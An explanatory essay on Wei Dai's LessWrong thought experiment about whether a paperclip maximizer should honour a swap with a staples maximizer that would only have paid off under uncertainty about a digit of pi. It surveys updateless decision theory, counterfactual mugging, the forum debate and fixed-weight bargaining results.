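# Wei Dai's Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty

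## The case of the paperclip maximizer and the staples maximizer

Wei Dai's problem about bargaining and logical uncertainty is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its goals and beliefs. Two agents with different goals would both have gained from a deal while neither knew a certain digit of pi. Now that they know the digit, one of them has nothing left to gain, but the other asks for the deal to go through anyway. The question is whether an agent should honour bargains it would have made when it didn't know the mathematical facts it knows now.

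Dai is a cryptographer whose 1998 proposal for digital money was cited in the bitcoin white paper. Dai posted the problem on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates the post to 21 March 2012.

The post, *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), opens with a paperclip maximizer, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and nothing else. It wakes up and hears from Omega, the stock character in these problems: an honest and reliable predictor who sets the terms. Omega has calculated the millionth digit of pi and found it odd. Had the digit been even, Omega would have made a universe able to produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples, and would have given control of it to a staples maximizer. Since the digit is odd, Omega made a universe able to produce 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples,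 and gave control to the paperclip maximizer. The paperclip maximizer runs the calculation itself and gets the same answer. (Some stored copies of the post have lost their superscripts and print the larger number as "1020" and the smaller as "1010", which makes the two look almost equal and the case look pointless.)

So whatever the digit turned out to be, the agent in charge would have a universe badly suited to making its own product and very well suited to making the other agent's.

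A staples maximizer now arrives and asks for control. It argues that the paperclip maximizer, before it knew the digit, would have wanted to precommit to a swap, binding itself in advance to hand the universe to the staples maximizer if it found itself in charge.

Both agents know the digit when the staples maximizer makes its request, so it can only appeal to the paperclip maximizer's past uncertainty. But the paperclip maximizer may never have been uncertain, since Dai describes no earlier moment at which it didn't know the digit. The two agents never made the deal, and the story describes no occasion on which they could have.

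### The arithmetic of the swap

Both agents care only about the expected number of their own product. At even odds on the digit, the paperclip maximizer faces these prospects (the staples maximizer's are the mirror image):

| What each agent would do if in charge | Expected paperclips, digit unknown | Paperclips, digit known to be odd |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep control | 5 × 10^9 | 10^10 |
| Both hand over control | 5 × 10^19 | 0 |
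| Paperclip maximizer keeps, staples maximizer hands over | 5 × 10^19 + 5 × 10^9 | 10^10 |
| Paperclip maximizer hands over, staples maximizer keeps | 0 | 0 |

If both keep control, the paperclip maximizer has a 1/2 chance of 10^10 paperclips, which is 5 × 10^9 in expectation. If both hand over control, it has a 1/2 chance of 10^20, or 5 × 10^19 in expectation. Handing over is better by a factor of ten billion for both maximizers.

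Both maximizers would prefer the swap given almost any doubt about the digit, even if the odds were far from even. Let p be the probability that the digit is even. The paperclip maximizer gets p × 10^20 expected paperclips with the swap and (1 − p) × 10^10 without it, so it prefers the swap whenever p is above roughly one in ten billion. The staples maximizer prefers the swap whenever the probability of an odd digit is above that same level.

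The paperclip maximizer, however, is no longer uncertain, and the right-hand column describes its situation. It gets 10^10 paperclips if it keeps control and none if it hands it over. The staples maximizer can offer nothing in return, because the universe in which it would have repaid the favour does not exist.

A commenter under Dai's post pointed out that the middle column is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The paperclip maximizer does best if it keeps control while the staples maximizer would have given it up. So the request makes sense only if the staples maximizer really would have handed over the other universe. Dai's post does not say so explicitly. Another commenter took it as implied, reasoning that nobody would have a reason to trade with an unknown algorithm.

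### Counterfactual mugging and the updateless answer

An older problem kept many people on LessWrong from dismissing the idea of giving something up for a benefit that can no longer arrive, though it sounds like a mistake. Vladimir Nesov had posed the problem there in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega says that it has tossed a fair coin, that the coin came up tails, and that it would like $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to someone who would hand over the $100 on tails. Omega can predict what a person would do, so bluffing would not work.

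Keeping the money looks obviously right once the coin has landed, but before the toss, paying has the higher expected value. A policy of refusing is worth $0, since no money changes hands whichever way the coin lands. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950. Nesov also rules out the usual ways out of the problem by stipulating that the deal is unique, that Omega will never return, and that the coin landed the same way in practically all parallel worlds, so the payer can't count on gains in worlds where it landed heads.

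Someone who knew of the game in advance could precommit to paying. In Nesov's example, they sign a contract with a third party under which they forfeit $1,000 if they don't pay Omega the $100, which makes paying the cheaper option. But the person in the story first hears of the game after the coin toss, when it is too late to sign such a contract.

The two best-known decision theories both handle this badly. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause, and evidential decision theory ranks them by what they are evidence for. Agents of both kinds refuse to pay when Omega asks, even though they would have agreed if asked early enough, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains. For the causal agent, that means before Omega takes the scan it uses to make its prediction. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself whenever it sees such a game coming, so it lacks reflective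 consistency, which means not wanting to replace one's own way of deciding.

Dai proposed his own remedy, later named updateless decision theory (UDT), in an August 2009 post called *Towards a New Decision Theory*. A UDT agent picks the policy that looks best given its starting beliefs and does not revise that choice after making observations. A policy is a plan that specifies an action for every observation the agent might make.

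Dai modeled the mugging as a short computer program that runs once for each side of the coin. The agent starts with $100. If it pays, it ends with $0 on the losing side and $10,100 on the winning side, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 either way. The difference is Nesov's $4,950, so the UDT agent pays. When the agent sees that the coin landed on the losing side, it learns which part of its plan to carry out, but the averages don't change. The LessWrong writer cousin_it explained it the same way, more informally, in *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010). The decision affects both the heads universe and the tails universe, which have equal weight, so agreeing to pay wins more overall.

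The first version of the theory had a flaw that shows why the choice has to be among whole policies. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers it $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing, however, if its answer differs from the one it would have given had the coin landed the other way. The 2009 version evaluated one action at a time, for the observation actually received, and an agent built that way could settle on $10 if it expected its counterpart to say $10. Dai repaired this in 2010. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the repaired version out formally. Before looking at any input, the agent computes for every possible policy f the expected utility

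EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where E runs over the possible histories of the world, U(E) is how much the agent values a history, and M(f, E) is the probability it gives to that history if it adopts f. It selects the policy with the highest total, and only then looks at its input and does what the policy prescribes. In the coin example it compares "always say $20" with "always say $10" and takes the $20.

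If a coin toss replaces the digit of pi and each maximizer expects the other to reciprocate, then under this procedure handing over control is the better policy by a factor of ten billion. The paperclip maximizer should therefore give up the universe, for the same reason that the UDT agent gives up its $100.

### What changes when the coin is a digit of pi

The difficulty arises because Dai used the parity of the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin toss. If a coin lands tails, one can still describe in full, without contradiction, a world in which it landed heads. But the parity of the digit follows from the definition of pi, so a world in which the digit is even is impossible, however natural it may be to give it a probability of one half before doing the calculation.

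The probability of one half expresses logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a fact that one has not computed but that follows from what one already accepts. An uncomputed fact used in place of a coin toss, like the digit here, is called a logical coin. Such uncertainty is ordinary. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a paper on a close relative of UDT, gives the example of mathematicians who reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either that statement or its negation is probably a contradiction.

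Writing down rules for logical uncertainty is harder. In ordinary probability theory, anyone who is certain of the axioms must also be certain of everything they entail, including every digit of pi. A commenter on cousin_it's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) concluded from this that even odds on the millionth digit cannot be consistent. Another replied that they are consistent with what a person knows before doing the calculation. The second commenter seems right about ordinary usage, but standard theory does not cover a reasoner who has accepted the premises and not yet worked out the conclusion. One aim of *Logical Induction* (2016) was to supply methods for such reasoners, whose computing resources are limited.

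Dai's original version of UDT did not settle how to treat a logical coin. In 2009, Dai called mathematical uncertainty an open problem and assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for forming beliefs about it. UDT therefore had a clear rule for tossed coins, which was to keep weighing both outcomes after seeing one of them, but no clear rule for calculations. Logical updatelessness extends the rule to calculations, so the agent chooses policies from its earlier uncertainty about mathematics even after computing the answer. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, lists logical updatelessness among the major open problems of decision theory. As late as 2023, Dai wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that it was not clear how to make the most obvious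 version work.

A week after Dai's post, a post by cousin_it treated the bargaining problem as a counterfactual mugging with a logical coin. Someone designing an agent today, without knowing the digit that decides the coin, would probably want the agent to pay later even if it has a proof that it lost. To an agent with that proof, the request looks more like being told to pay because 2+2=4.

### Dai's dilemma

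Dai gives no verdict on the request and raises a difficulty for each answer.

If the staples maximizer is right, the general principle seems to be that agents should act as if they had precommitted to deals they would have made in ignorance of logical facts they actually possess. This principle isn't limited to the millionth digit of pi. Dai asks what deal one would have made without knowing that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1+1=2. Suppose a stranger claims someone's house on the ground that, if 1+1 had been 3, the stranger would have owned a far better one and given it away. Hardly anyone would agree to this, yet the claim has the same form as the staples maximizer's, and the visible difference is the length of the calculation. Someone who accepts the staples maximizer's claim but rejects the stranger's has to say how much mathematics an agent should ignore.

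If the staples maximizer is wrong, the paperclip maximizer keeps its 10^10 paperclips, and Dai asks whether it should also have refused the swap before it knew the digit. Refusing then would give up a ten-billion-fold improvement in expected paperclips. If it would accept then but refuse after calculating the digit, it can get the benefit only by binding itself to the deal before it does the calculation, even though its goals never change. UDT was attractive largely because it made that kind of precommitment unnecessary.

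In the comments, Dai pressed this point with a variant in which the agent really doesn't know the digit. Omega explains the setup without revealing the digit, which the agent cannot yet compute but will be able to later. Omega then offers to turn the agent into one that would hand over control. Accepting seems right, since a 1/2 chance of 10^20 paperclips is better than a 1/2 chance of 10^10. But an agent that needs this change in order to hand over control is not reflectively consistent, and Dai asked what decision theory could justify declining the offer.

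The post has a second example, which Dai meant to be closer to real life. Two people are building an AI together and negotiating over its goals. They do not know how capable it will be, or how efficiently it will serve what each of them wants. They could agree now on a weighted average of their two utility functions (numerical scores for how much each person values each outcome), with weights that will probably look wrong later. Or they could program in both functions separately and have the AI work out the weights by a formal bargaining rule once it knows more. If they wait, they lose some deals that would benefit both sides, because those deals exist only while both are uncertain. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes this point about agreements reached before a rapid advance in AI. Dai adds a stranger possibility, which is to follow the staples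 maximizer's reasoning and bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

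## Should the paperclip maximizer hand over control?

The fullest argument for handing over control came from cousin_it, who had first made it in a chat with Dai. It appeared as a comment under *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* and then in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*. (*Naturalistic Logical Updates*, a 2016 post that develops the idea further, gives cousin_it's name as Vladimir Slepnev.) The argument is about the mugging with a digit of pi as the coin, and it has six steps:

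1. A good decision theory always does what it would have precommitted to doing.
2. Precommitting is like writing a successor: an AI chooses the program that will later act in its place.
3. Suppose the successor will face the mugging, and the AI that writes it collects whatever it wins or loses. The writer can't compute the digit, but the successor will have all the computing power it needs.
4. The writer has only one bit to supply, which is whether the successor pays when Omega asks.
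5. Supplying "pay" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd.
6. So an AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi wants its successor to pay. By step 1, it should also pay when it faces Omega itself, even if it has already computed the digit.

The writer should accept the bet if the chance of winning is above about 1 percent. In the bargaining case, the bit is "hand over" or "keep", and "hand over" is a good bet if the staples maximizer's program contains the matching bit.

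The argument covers only facts that the writer could not work out, which bears on Dai's worry about 1+1=2. A writer who already knows the answer gives no chance to the outcome in which it would win, so it declines the bet and its successor owes nothing. A commenter under cousin_it's post made this point about a coin as simple as "1≠1".

cousin_it also suggested that the argument might only show that it is weird to represent logical uncertainty with probabilities. That would be an expensive way out, because an AI that can't weigh the possible results of an unfinished calculation can't plan around it.

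### Acting as one would have precommitted

The case for step 1 is good when the agent learns something by observation. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an AI that trades on the stock market and a researcher who can predict it perfectly. The researcher has a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million, and will release it only if quite sure that the AI will pay. If the AI decides after the release, it pays because that is cheaper, so the researcher releases the virus. An AI that follows the best overall policy refuses to pay, and the researcher never releases it.

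Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that chooses among policies can always imitate one that reacts to its observations, but the reverse isn't true. They trace the idea of choosing among whole policies to the philosopher David Gauthier, who advocated it in 1994. But the AI in their example observes the virus rather than deducing it, and the dispute is over whether the same reasoning applies to deductions.

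Nesov thought step 1 was a dangerous way to put it. Under Dai's post, he described precommitment as a clumsy substitute for coordination, because it requires an agent to get far enough into the past and plan for every detail of what might follow. Agents that coordinate only need some knowledge in common. They set aside whatever they don't share and choose a joint strategy, and then each uses its own knowledge to work out what to do under that strategy. In the ordinary mugging, the two possible versions of the payer differ only in how the coin landed, so they set that aside and agree to pay. The two maximizers, however, both know the digit. Nesov saw no reason for them to discard a fact they share just because they might have lacked it earlier. By his reasoning, they should use it to favour the only world consistent with it, so the paperclip maximizer keeps everything.

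Dai replied with a variant in which Omega offers to rewrite the agent before it knows the digit. Nesov asked why the agent wouldn't wait and compute the digit first, since a decision that requires no action now can be left for later. He made exceptions for an agent that will have less computing power later and for one that has to signal its commitment to players who couldn't follow its later reasoning. Dai stipulated that the agent would have enough computing power later, and repeated the question. Dai seems to have the stronger argument, because an agent that waits will end up keeping control, which is by far the worse policy for both sides while the digit is unknown.

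Still, the variant gives the agent a period of ignorance that the original story doesn't mention. One participant in the discussion of cousin_it's post thought that keeping the designer's uncertainty fixed was very likely right for someone asking what kind of AI to write. Dai was asking which decision theory to follow oneself, which the participant considered much harder. The successor argument is strong as advice to designers, but for a paperclip maximizer that has always known the digit, it depends entirely on step 1.

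### Whether the successor should check the digit

Nesov also objected to step 4. The writer can't compute the digit but can refer to it, so it could write a successor that computes the digit and acts on the result. A strategy can depend on a future calculation just as it can depend on a future observation. If Nesov is right, the writer has more than one bit to supply, and the successor can know the digit before it decides.

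cousin_it at first thought this killed the argument, then added a note that it didn't. The thread credits the reason to a commenter named Tyrrell. Omega asks for money only if the digit is odd, so a successor that hears the request already knows the digit. "Pay if the digit is even" is an instruction that it will never have occasion to follow. The only instruction that matters is what to do when asked.

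Nesov accepted that there was just one bit and said it should be "don't cooperate". He agreed with cousin_it about what the writer had to choose but valued the choice differently. For cousin_it, the writer weighs "pay" by its own 50/50 odds on whether the digit is odd. For Nesov, "pay" takes effect only where the digit is odd, and there is then no other branch for the payment to benefit. He remarked that this was new for UDT, which normally ignores what an observation implies about the world.

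### Nesov's case for refusing

This rests on a distinction between learning where one is and learning what exists. In Nesov's view, an observation can give an agent only the first kind of information. After a coin toss, the agent learns which outcome it is in, but both outcomes still exist, or at least still count equally. A mathematical fact can give the agent the second kind. Once the agent knows the digit is odd, it knows that the world with an even digit doesn't exist and has no value, so the staples maximizer has nothing to offer.

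A commenter under cousin_it's post explained the difference with boxes and calculators. Someone who works out a mathematical result knows what every working calculator in every possible world will display, but someone who finds a box empty knows that a similar box is full in some possible worlds.

Another commenter there doubted that the distinction is so clear. Suppose a safe contains some ordinary fact about the world, and its combination is the solution to a mathematical problem. Not knowing the fact then feels just like not knowing the solution. Nesov could grant that the two kinds of ignorance can feel alike, because his claim is about what remains to care about after the ignorance is gone.

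Nesov himself lost confidence when he looked at the game the two maximizers would be playing before either knew the digit. That game is a prisoner's dilemma with an unusually small incentive to defect. Cooperation brings 5 × 10^19 expected paperclips, and keeping control while the other side gives it up adds only 5 × 10^9, or one part in ten billion.

Once both maximizers know the digit, they have no game left to play, because the one in control, which Nesov called the winner, has nothing more to gain and the loser has no means of bargaining. It bothered Nesov that this happens whatever the digit turns out to be. Each side's prospects fall from 5 × 10^19 to 5 × 10^9 as soon as both can do the calculation, and he felt there should be some way to keep the larger number achievable.

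Nesov suggested that four agents might have to coordinate: the actual winner and loser, and an impossible pair who live where the digit is even. The impossible pair would know that they are impossible. Nesov compared them to a formal theory that combines the usual axioms of arithmetic with the claim that those axioms are inconsistent, since one can still reason within such a theory. If the four agents discard the beliefs they don't share, they discard their beliefs about the digit, and their joint strategy is to hand over control. Nesov had used the same coordination procedure to justify keeping control. The procedure gives opposite answers depending on which agents are included, and it doesn't determine whether to include impossible ones.

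Nesov then went back to arguing for refusal. He reasoned that the 10^20 is a prize for the loser that only the winner can give, and that a winner that knows it has won has no motive to give it. In his view, this knowledge strengthens the winner at the loser's expense, so the prize disappears. He withdrew this argument too in an edit, and wrote that he no longer knew the correct decision or how to think about such decisions. Dai answered, "Good, I'm in a similar state." More than a decade later, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai was still unsure whether UDT was on the right track.

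### A related case in which knowing more hurts

Both of them noticed a resemblance to "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. In this version, the agent can work out what the predictor did, after which taking both boxes looks better by $1,000. The predictor can foresee this without simulating the agent in detail, so it leaves the closed box empty.

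*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* (2015) gives a formal version, credited to Slepnev. The predictor searches for proofs about the agent in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, up to a fixed length. The agent has no length limit but uses the weaker axioms of arithmetic. It can reproduce the predictor's entire search, so whatever the predictor did, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes yields the higher sum it is looking for. The predictor proves that this will happen, and the agent gets $1,000. If the two swap proof systems, the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove that the predictor fills the closed box exactly when the agent takes it alone, so the agent takes only that box and gets $1,000,000.

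Nesov's description fits both problems. The agent does worse because it takes too much information into account, although its decision looks correct once it has done so. Dai thought the right choice was clearer in the Newcomb case. That seems right, and a likely reason is that the right sort of agent actually receives the million dollars. A paperclip maximizer that hands over control in the odd world gets no paperclips, and the ones it would have gained exist in no world. The comparison shows that ignoring a calculation can benefit an agent, but only where the reward is possible.

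### Counting other Omegas

Some commenters looked for a reason to hand over control that didn't involve impossible worlds. One proposed an argument under Dai's post but called it cheating. The commenter argued that about half of all logical coins land heads, so an agent that might meet many Omegas, each with its own digit, does better if it always hands over control. Its gains on the digits that are actually even outweigh its losses on the odd ones.

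Nesov agreed that it was. An agent that keeps control every time does well at the problem as posed, since it gets the whole of each pie it meets. Dividing all possible pies at once is a different problem. He said that cooperation is right to the extent that nobody can isolate one case from the others, but that the thought experiment should then be restated to include them. The commenter agreed.

The answer to the restated problem depends on how Omega picked the digit. Another commenter suggested that the paperclip maximizer should cooperate if a quantum coin had selected which digit to check. Omega could then have landed on an even digit without any change to mathematics, so the problem is an ordinary coin toss again. A million is a round number, so Omega may instead have gone through round numbers until it found one whose digit was odd. The answer would then depend on why it was looking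 for odd digits.

Someone who knows the digits can exploit an agent that always pays by offering it only losing bets. A commenter raised this problem in 2009 under *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov's post on the mugging with a digit of pi. Nesov replied that Omega isn't trying to win and decides to run the game regardless of how the digit turns out. That protects the agent in the thought experiment, but an agent dealing with a stranger would have little reason to assume the same.

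A commenter under cousin_it's post proposed a version of the argument that doesn't depend on pi. Vast numbers of parallel universes presumably contain games like this one, with the roles reversed in about half of them, so a paperclip maximizer that hands over control here can expect staples maximizers to do the same elsewhere. The commenter recognized that this works only because paperclips have nothing to do with the digit. It might fail for an agent that wanted pieces of paper stating that the millionth digit of pi is odd. Where the argument works, it gives the paperclip maximizer a sound reason to hand over control, but that reason doesn't depend on what the agent would have agreed to in ignorance of mathematics.

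### Whether the counterfactual has an answer

Another way to argue against handing over control is to deny that the deal has definite terms. The staples maximizer's claim depends on what would have happened if the digit had been even, and perhaps there is no fact about that.

Nesov had addressed this difficulty in the 2009 post. In his example, the 10,001st digit of pi is 5, and Omega will pay $10,000 if the agent would have handed over $100 had the digit been even. Suppose the agent's program is "if the digit is odd, give $100", so it would give nothing if the digit were even. Omega can't discover this by running the program, because the program computes the digit, gets an odd number, and pays. Nesov's solution was for Omega to replace the test "is the digit odd?" with "false" before running the program. The edited program gives nothing, so Omega keeps its $10,000. The edit introduces no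 contradiction, because the result is a valid program, though a different one.

The edit is easy for a coin toss because the result enters the program at one identifiable place. A fact about pi might be buried anywhere in obscure machine code, and Nesov relied on the meaning of the question to locate it. A commenter showed how much can depend on the location by asking what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies in decimal would get 30 + 8 = 38, but someone who multiplies in binary may never use the fact that 3 × 3 = 9, so it is unclear what would change. Nesov asked in reply which "3 × 3" the commenter meant, because the question makes sense only when it refers to a particular part of a particular system.

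Dai first asked whether Nesov would still pay if the digit were replaced by the number 0, and how Omega would compute a world in which 0 is odd. Dai concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if the 10,001st digit were even. Omega's result is more or less arbitrary and depends on its program. An agent that knew that program would rewrite itself to get the result that earned the reward. No decision procedure could then be reflectively consistent across all such problems, because each Omega would reward a different rewriting. This problem does not arise if Omega asks only what the agent would do on being *told* that the digit is even, since Omega can run the agent's unedited program on that message.

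Dai also noticed that code editing gives the agent a reason to pay that doesn't depend on impossible worlds. If Omega runs edited copies, an agent that calculates that the digit is odd can't tell whether it is the original or a copy whose code Omega changed to give that result, so it should act as if it didn't know the digit. But this reason applies only if somebody runs the copies, and the bargaining story mentions no copies.

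In 2012, a commenter named jacobt raised the objection again under cousin_it's post, arguing that the mugging with a logical coin is not well defined. An agent that verified the digit would have found its true value, so there is no fact about what it would have done after verifying the opposite. One proposed repair was to compare proof lengths. Suppose the digit is odd. Anything follows from a falsehood, so "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both provable, and Omega should go by whichever has the shorter proof. Another commenter replied that this comes down to whether it is quicker to prove that the agent pays than to prove that the digit is odd. An agent could then lose the reward merely because the digit was easy to compute, which seems unfair.

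Dai agreed that the mugging had this flaw but said that the bargaining problem did not. Stating the mugging requires saying what Omega does, which depends on what the agent would do in an impossible case. In the bargaining problem, Omega only computes a digit and makes a universe. The two agents have to work out how the staples maximizer, if it had been in charge, would have judged the paperclip maximizer, so that judgment is part of the solution rather than the problem statement.

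This defends the question but doesn't make it easier to answer. The paperclip maximizer still has to judge whether the staples maximizer would have handed over a universe that could not exist. To do that, it needs an account of what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Three years later, Soares and Fallenstein reported that no fully satisfactory account was available.

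## Bargaining before or after the facts are known

An agent that honours deals it never signed still has to work out their terms. In Dai's case, those terms depend on whether the two maximizers know the digit when they bargain.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Bargainers can apply this test before the facts are known, by comparing expected results, or afterward, by comparing actual results. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they fail to agree. In a simple trade, each party keeps what they started with, as the LessWrong post *Gains from trade* notes. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

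Once both maximizers know that the digit is odd, the paperclip maximizer gets its best outcome if they make no deal, so no trade can make it better off. Handing over control would still be Pareto-optimal, because undoing it would deprive the staples maximizer of its staples. But keeping control is also Pareto-optimal, and the paperclip maximizer can do that without anyone's agreement.

Before either agent knows the digit, both expect far more from the swap than from disagreement, and the swap is also the Nash bargaining solution.

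Adding the two goals together leads to the same place. Suppose that whoever has control must maximize paperclips plus m times staples, so that m is the number of paperclips a staple counts for. The instructions are then:

| Value of m | If the digit is odd | If the digit is even |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^-10 | Make paperclips | Make paperclips |
| Between 10^-10 and 10^10 | Make staples | Make paperclips |
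| Above 10^10 | Make staples | Make staples |

The middle row, where the maximizers swap control, covers twenty orders of magnitude, so they hardly need to negotiate over m. No row has each maximizer keeping control and making its own product, because that would require m to be below 10^-10 if the digit is odd and above 10^10 if it is even. Bargaining after the digit is calculated amounts to letting m depend on the digit in this way.

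### One weight for every game

Dai's post links to Stuart Armstrong's earlier post *If you don't know the name of the game, just tell me* (2010), which explains the disadvantage of a moving weight. In Armstrong's example, two players can take €1 and €3, €2 each, or €3 and €1, and they get nothing if they fail to agree. Another option gives one particular player an aircraft carrier and the other nothing.

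A standard rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each player the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Here that means a half chance of the carrier for one player and a half chance of €3 for the other. (Armstrong thought the Nash solution did better, but if the players value lotteries by their expected payoff, it gives nearly the same split.)

Suppose the players have to choose a rule before they learn which of them will get the offer. With the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each expects a quarter of a carrier and about a euro. If they instead agree that whoever gets the offer takes the carrier, each expects half a carrier. So the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which looks fair in each game, is worse for both players in expectation.

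Armstrong generalized this to any set of possible games with known probabilities. The players fix a positive number μ in advance and, in whichever game comes up, choose the outcome that maximizes U1 + μU2, where U1 and U2 are their utilities. This rule is always Pareto-optimal before the players know which game they will play. If another plan were better for both players in expectation, it would have a higher expected U1 + μU2, so it would have to give a higher U1 + μU2 than the rule does in at least one game. That is impossible, because the rule already picks the maximum in every game.

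The converse holds as well: any plan that is Pareto-optimal before the facts uses a single weight throughout. Since the players can mix plans by lottery, the pairs of expected utilities they can reach form a convex set, and a Pareto-optimal plan lies on its edge. A straight line touches the set at that point, and its slope gives μ. If the plan failed to maximize U1 + μU2 in one of the games, changing the outcome of that game would produce a point beyond the line, which is impossible. (Some games have several outcomes that tie for the maximum, so the players also need a rule for breaking ties.)

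The result extends to a series of games if the games are independent. It fails if the prize is a left shoe in the first game and the matching right shoe in the second, because winning the first changes what the second is worth.

One commenter pointed out that two UDT agents should be able to agree on the carrier even if they already know who has the offer, because they give equal weight to the world in which the other player has it. Armstrong agreed, and had noticed that Pareto-optimality across all the games forces both players to reason as in the counterfactual mugging. They were discussing Dai's problem two years before he posed it, with ordinary uncertainty instead of uncertainty about a digit of pi.

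The theorem doesn't determine μ. Each player wants the other's utility to count for as little as possible, so they have to bargain over μ, and Armstrong conceded that no way of choosing it is superior. They could use the Nash solution once, or set μ by how much each of them values a common currency. Another commenter suggested splitting μ into a fixed conversion rate between the two utilities and a measure of each player's importance, which they could renegotiate for each deal. Armstrong answered that every such change leaves them with less utility overall, though he wasn't claiming that humans do or should behave like his idealized agents.

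### Whether fairness should change with knowledge

A commenter called Perplexed objected that Armstrong hadn't found anything wrong with the standard solutions. Pareto-optimality depends on what the bargainers know, so it changes when they learn who has the offer. A bargain struck afterwards can be optimal by the new standard but not by the old one, and Perplexed saw no reason to call the old one correct. Perplexed thought Armstrong was really insisting on dynamic consistency, which means sticking to a plan after learning more. Armstrong replied that dynamic consistency followed from requiring Pareto-optimality across all the games, and that he hadn't added it as a separate assumption.

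Perplexed found that result obvious but suspect. Someone who never changes course travels farthest, but new information may show that the course was wrong. Armstrong's players may use what they learn to choose better actions, and Perplexed asked why their notion of fairness should be the only thing they may not revise. In Perplexed's view, people invented fairness to let agents with different aims cooperate, so they could strike a new bargain if new information suggested one. Otherwise an agent may end up with no reason to cooperate except "a commitment made back in his younger and more ignorant days".

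Armstrong and Perplexed agree on the mathematics. Armstrong's theorem shows how much an agent loses by renegotiating, as judged before the facts are known, and Perplexed asks why an agent that now knows the facts should care about that loss. A player that made the agreement can answer that it received something in return for its promise. Perplexed compared such commitments to lottery tickets that the players print and trade with each other. The paperclip maximizer in Dai's problem never made such a trade and may never have been ignorant of the facts, so Perplexed's question is harder to answer in Dai's case than in Armstrong's.

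### What the economics adds

Economists arrived at fixed weights long before Armstrong. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, summarize a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every individual and society itself maximize expected utility, and that society respects unanimous preferences formed before the facts are known. Then society must maximize a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

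The theorem assumes risks with known, objective probabilities, and a digit of pi has no objective probability of one half. The parties may only need to agree on the odds. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) states the condition this way, as a common prior. If the parties disagree, each will want to bet on its own view, and both would prefer a plan that shifts the weight toward whoever predicts better over one that keeps it fixed.

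Unanimous agreement also counts for less when people disagree about the odds. Pivato and Tchouante describe what the economist Philippe Mongin called spurious unanimity, where people differ in both their goals and their beliefs, but the differences cancel out and everyone prefers the same act. For example, if each maximizer were sure that the digit would favour it, both might welcome a winner-takes-all contest, although one of them would have to be wrong. This objection does not apply to Dai's maximizers, because both judge the swap by the same even odds. It is less clear how much their agreement should count for someone who has done the calculation.

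Perplexed had also advised Armstrong to read the economics of bargaining under incomplete information, where the parties are unsure what game they are playing. Armstrong replied that its standard solutions didn't seem to be dynamically consistent. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies the incomplete-information framework to agents in causally disconnected parts of a large universe, who cooperate because each one's choice is evidence of what similar agents will do. Although these agents are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances, Treutlein finds that they reach a Pareto-optimal outcome only if they all maximize the same weighted sum. He proposes the Nash solution as a focal point, an outcome each can expect the others to choose without discussion. Dai's maximizers would need something similar, since they never met to settle terms.

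### The two AI builders

Dai's two people building an AI are better placed than the maximizers, because they really are ignorant now and can write their agreement into the machine. But the weight they choose matters much more.

Suppose their AI will control 100 units of resources, each of which can serve either person's goals. There are two equally likely possibilities: a unit produces 3 points of value if used for the first person and 2 if used for the second, or 2 for the first and 3 for the second. If they agree now to weight their values equally, the AI will use everything for the person whose goals turn out easier to serve. That person gets 300 points and the other gets nothing, so each expects 150. If the AI instead applies the Nash solution once it knows the facts, with a disagreement point where both get nothing, it splits the resources evenly. The luckier person gets 150 points and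 the other gets 100, so each expects 125.

Waiting therefore lowers each one's expected value by a sixth. Fixing the weights leaves one of them with nothing. If they dislike that risk, though, their utility functions should already reflect it and lead the AI to share more evenly. By Armstrong's theorem, a contract under which the weight depends on what the AI learns also lowers their expected value, unless the different weights would have led to the same actions.

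Dai's third option was for the two people to bargain as if they knew even less than they do. Suppose both already know that the first person's goals are easier. If they pretend not to know this, equal weights still appear to give each person 150 points, but the second person is certain to get nothing. The second person would then have the same reason to refuse as the paperclip maximizer.

A builder who learns the facts while the AI is still under construction could also back out. Commenters on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* (2013) discussed this problem. (CEV is a proposal for an AI that would act on what humanity would want if it knew more.) The post argues that an AI serving many people has to maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, or it may make choices that are worse for all of them.

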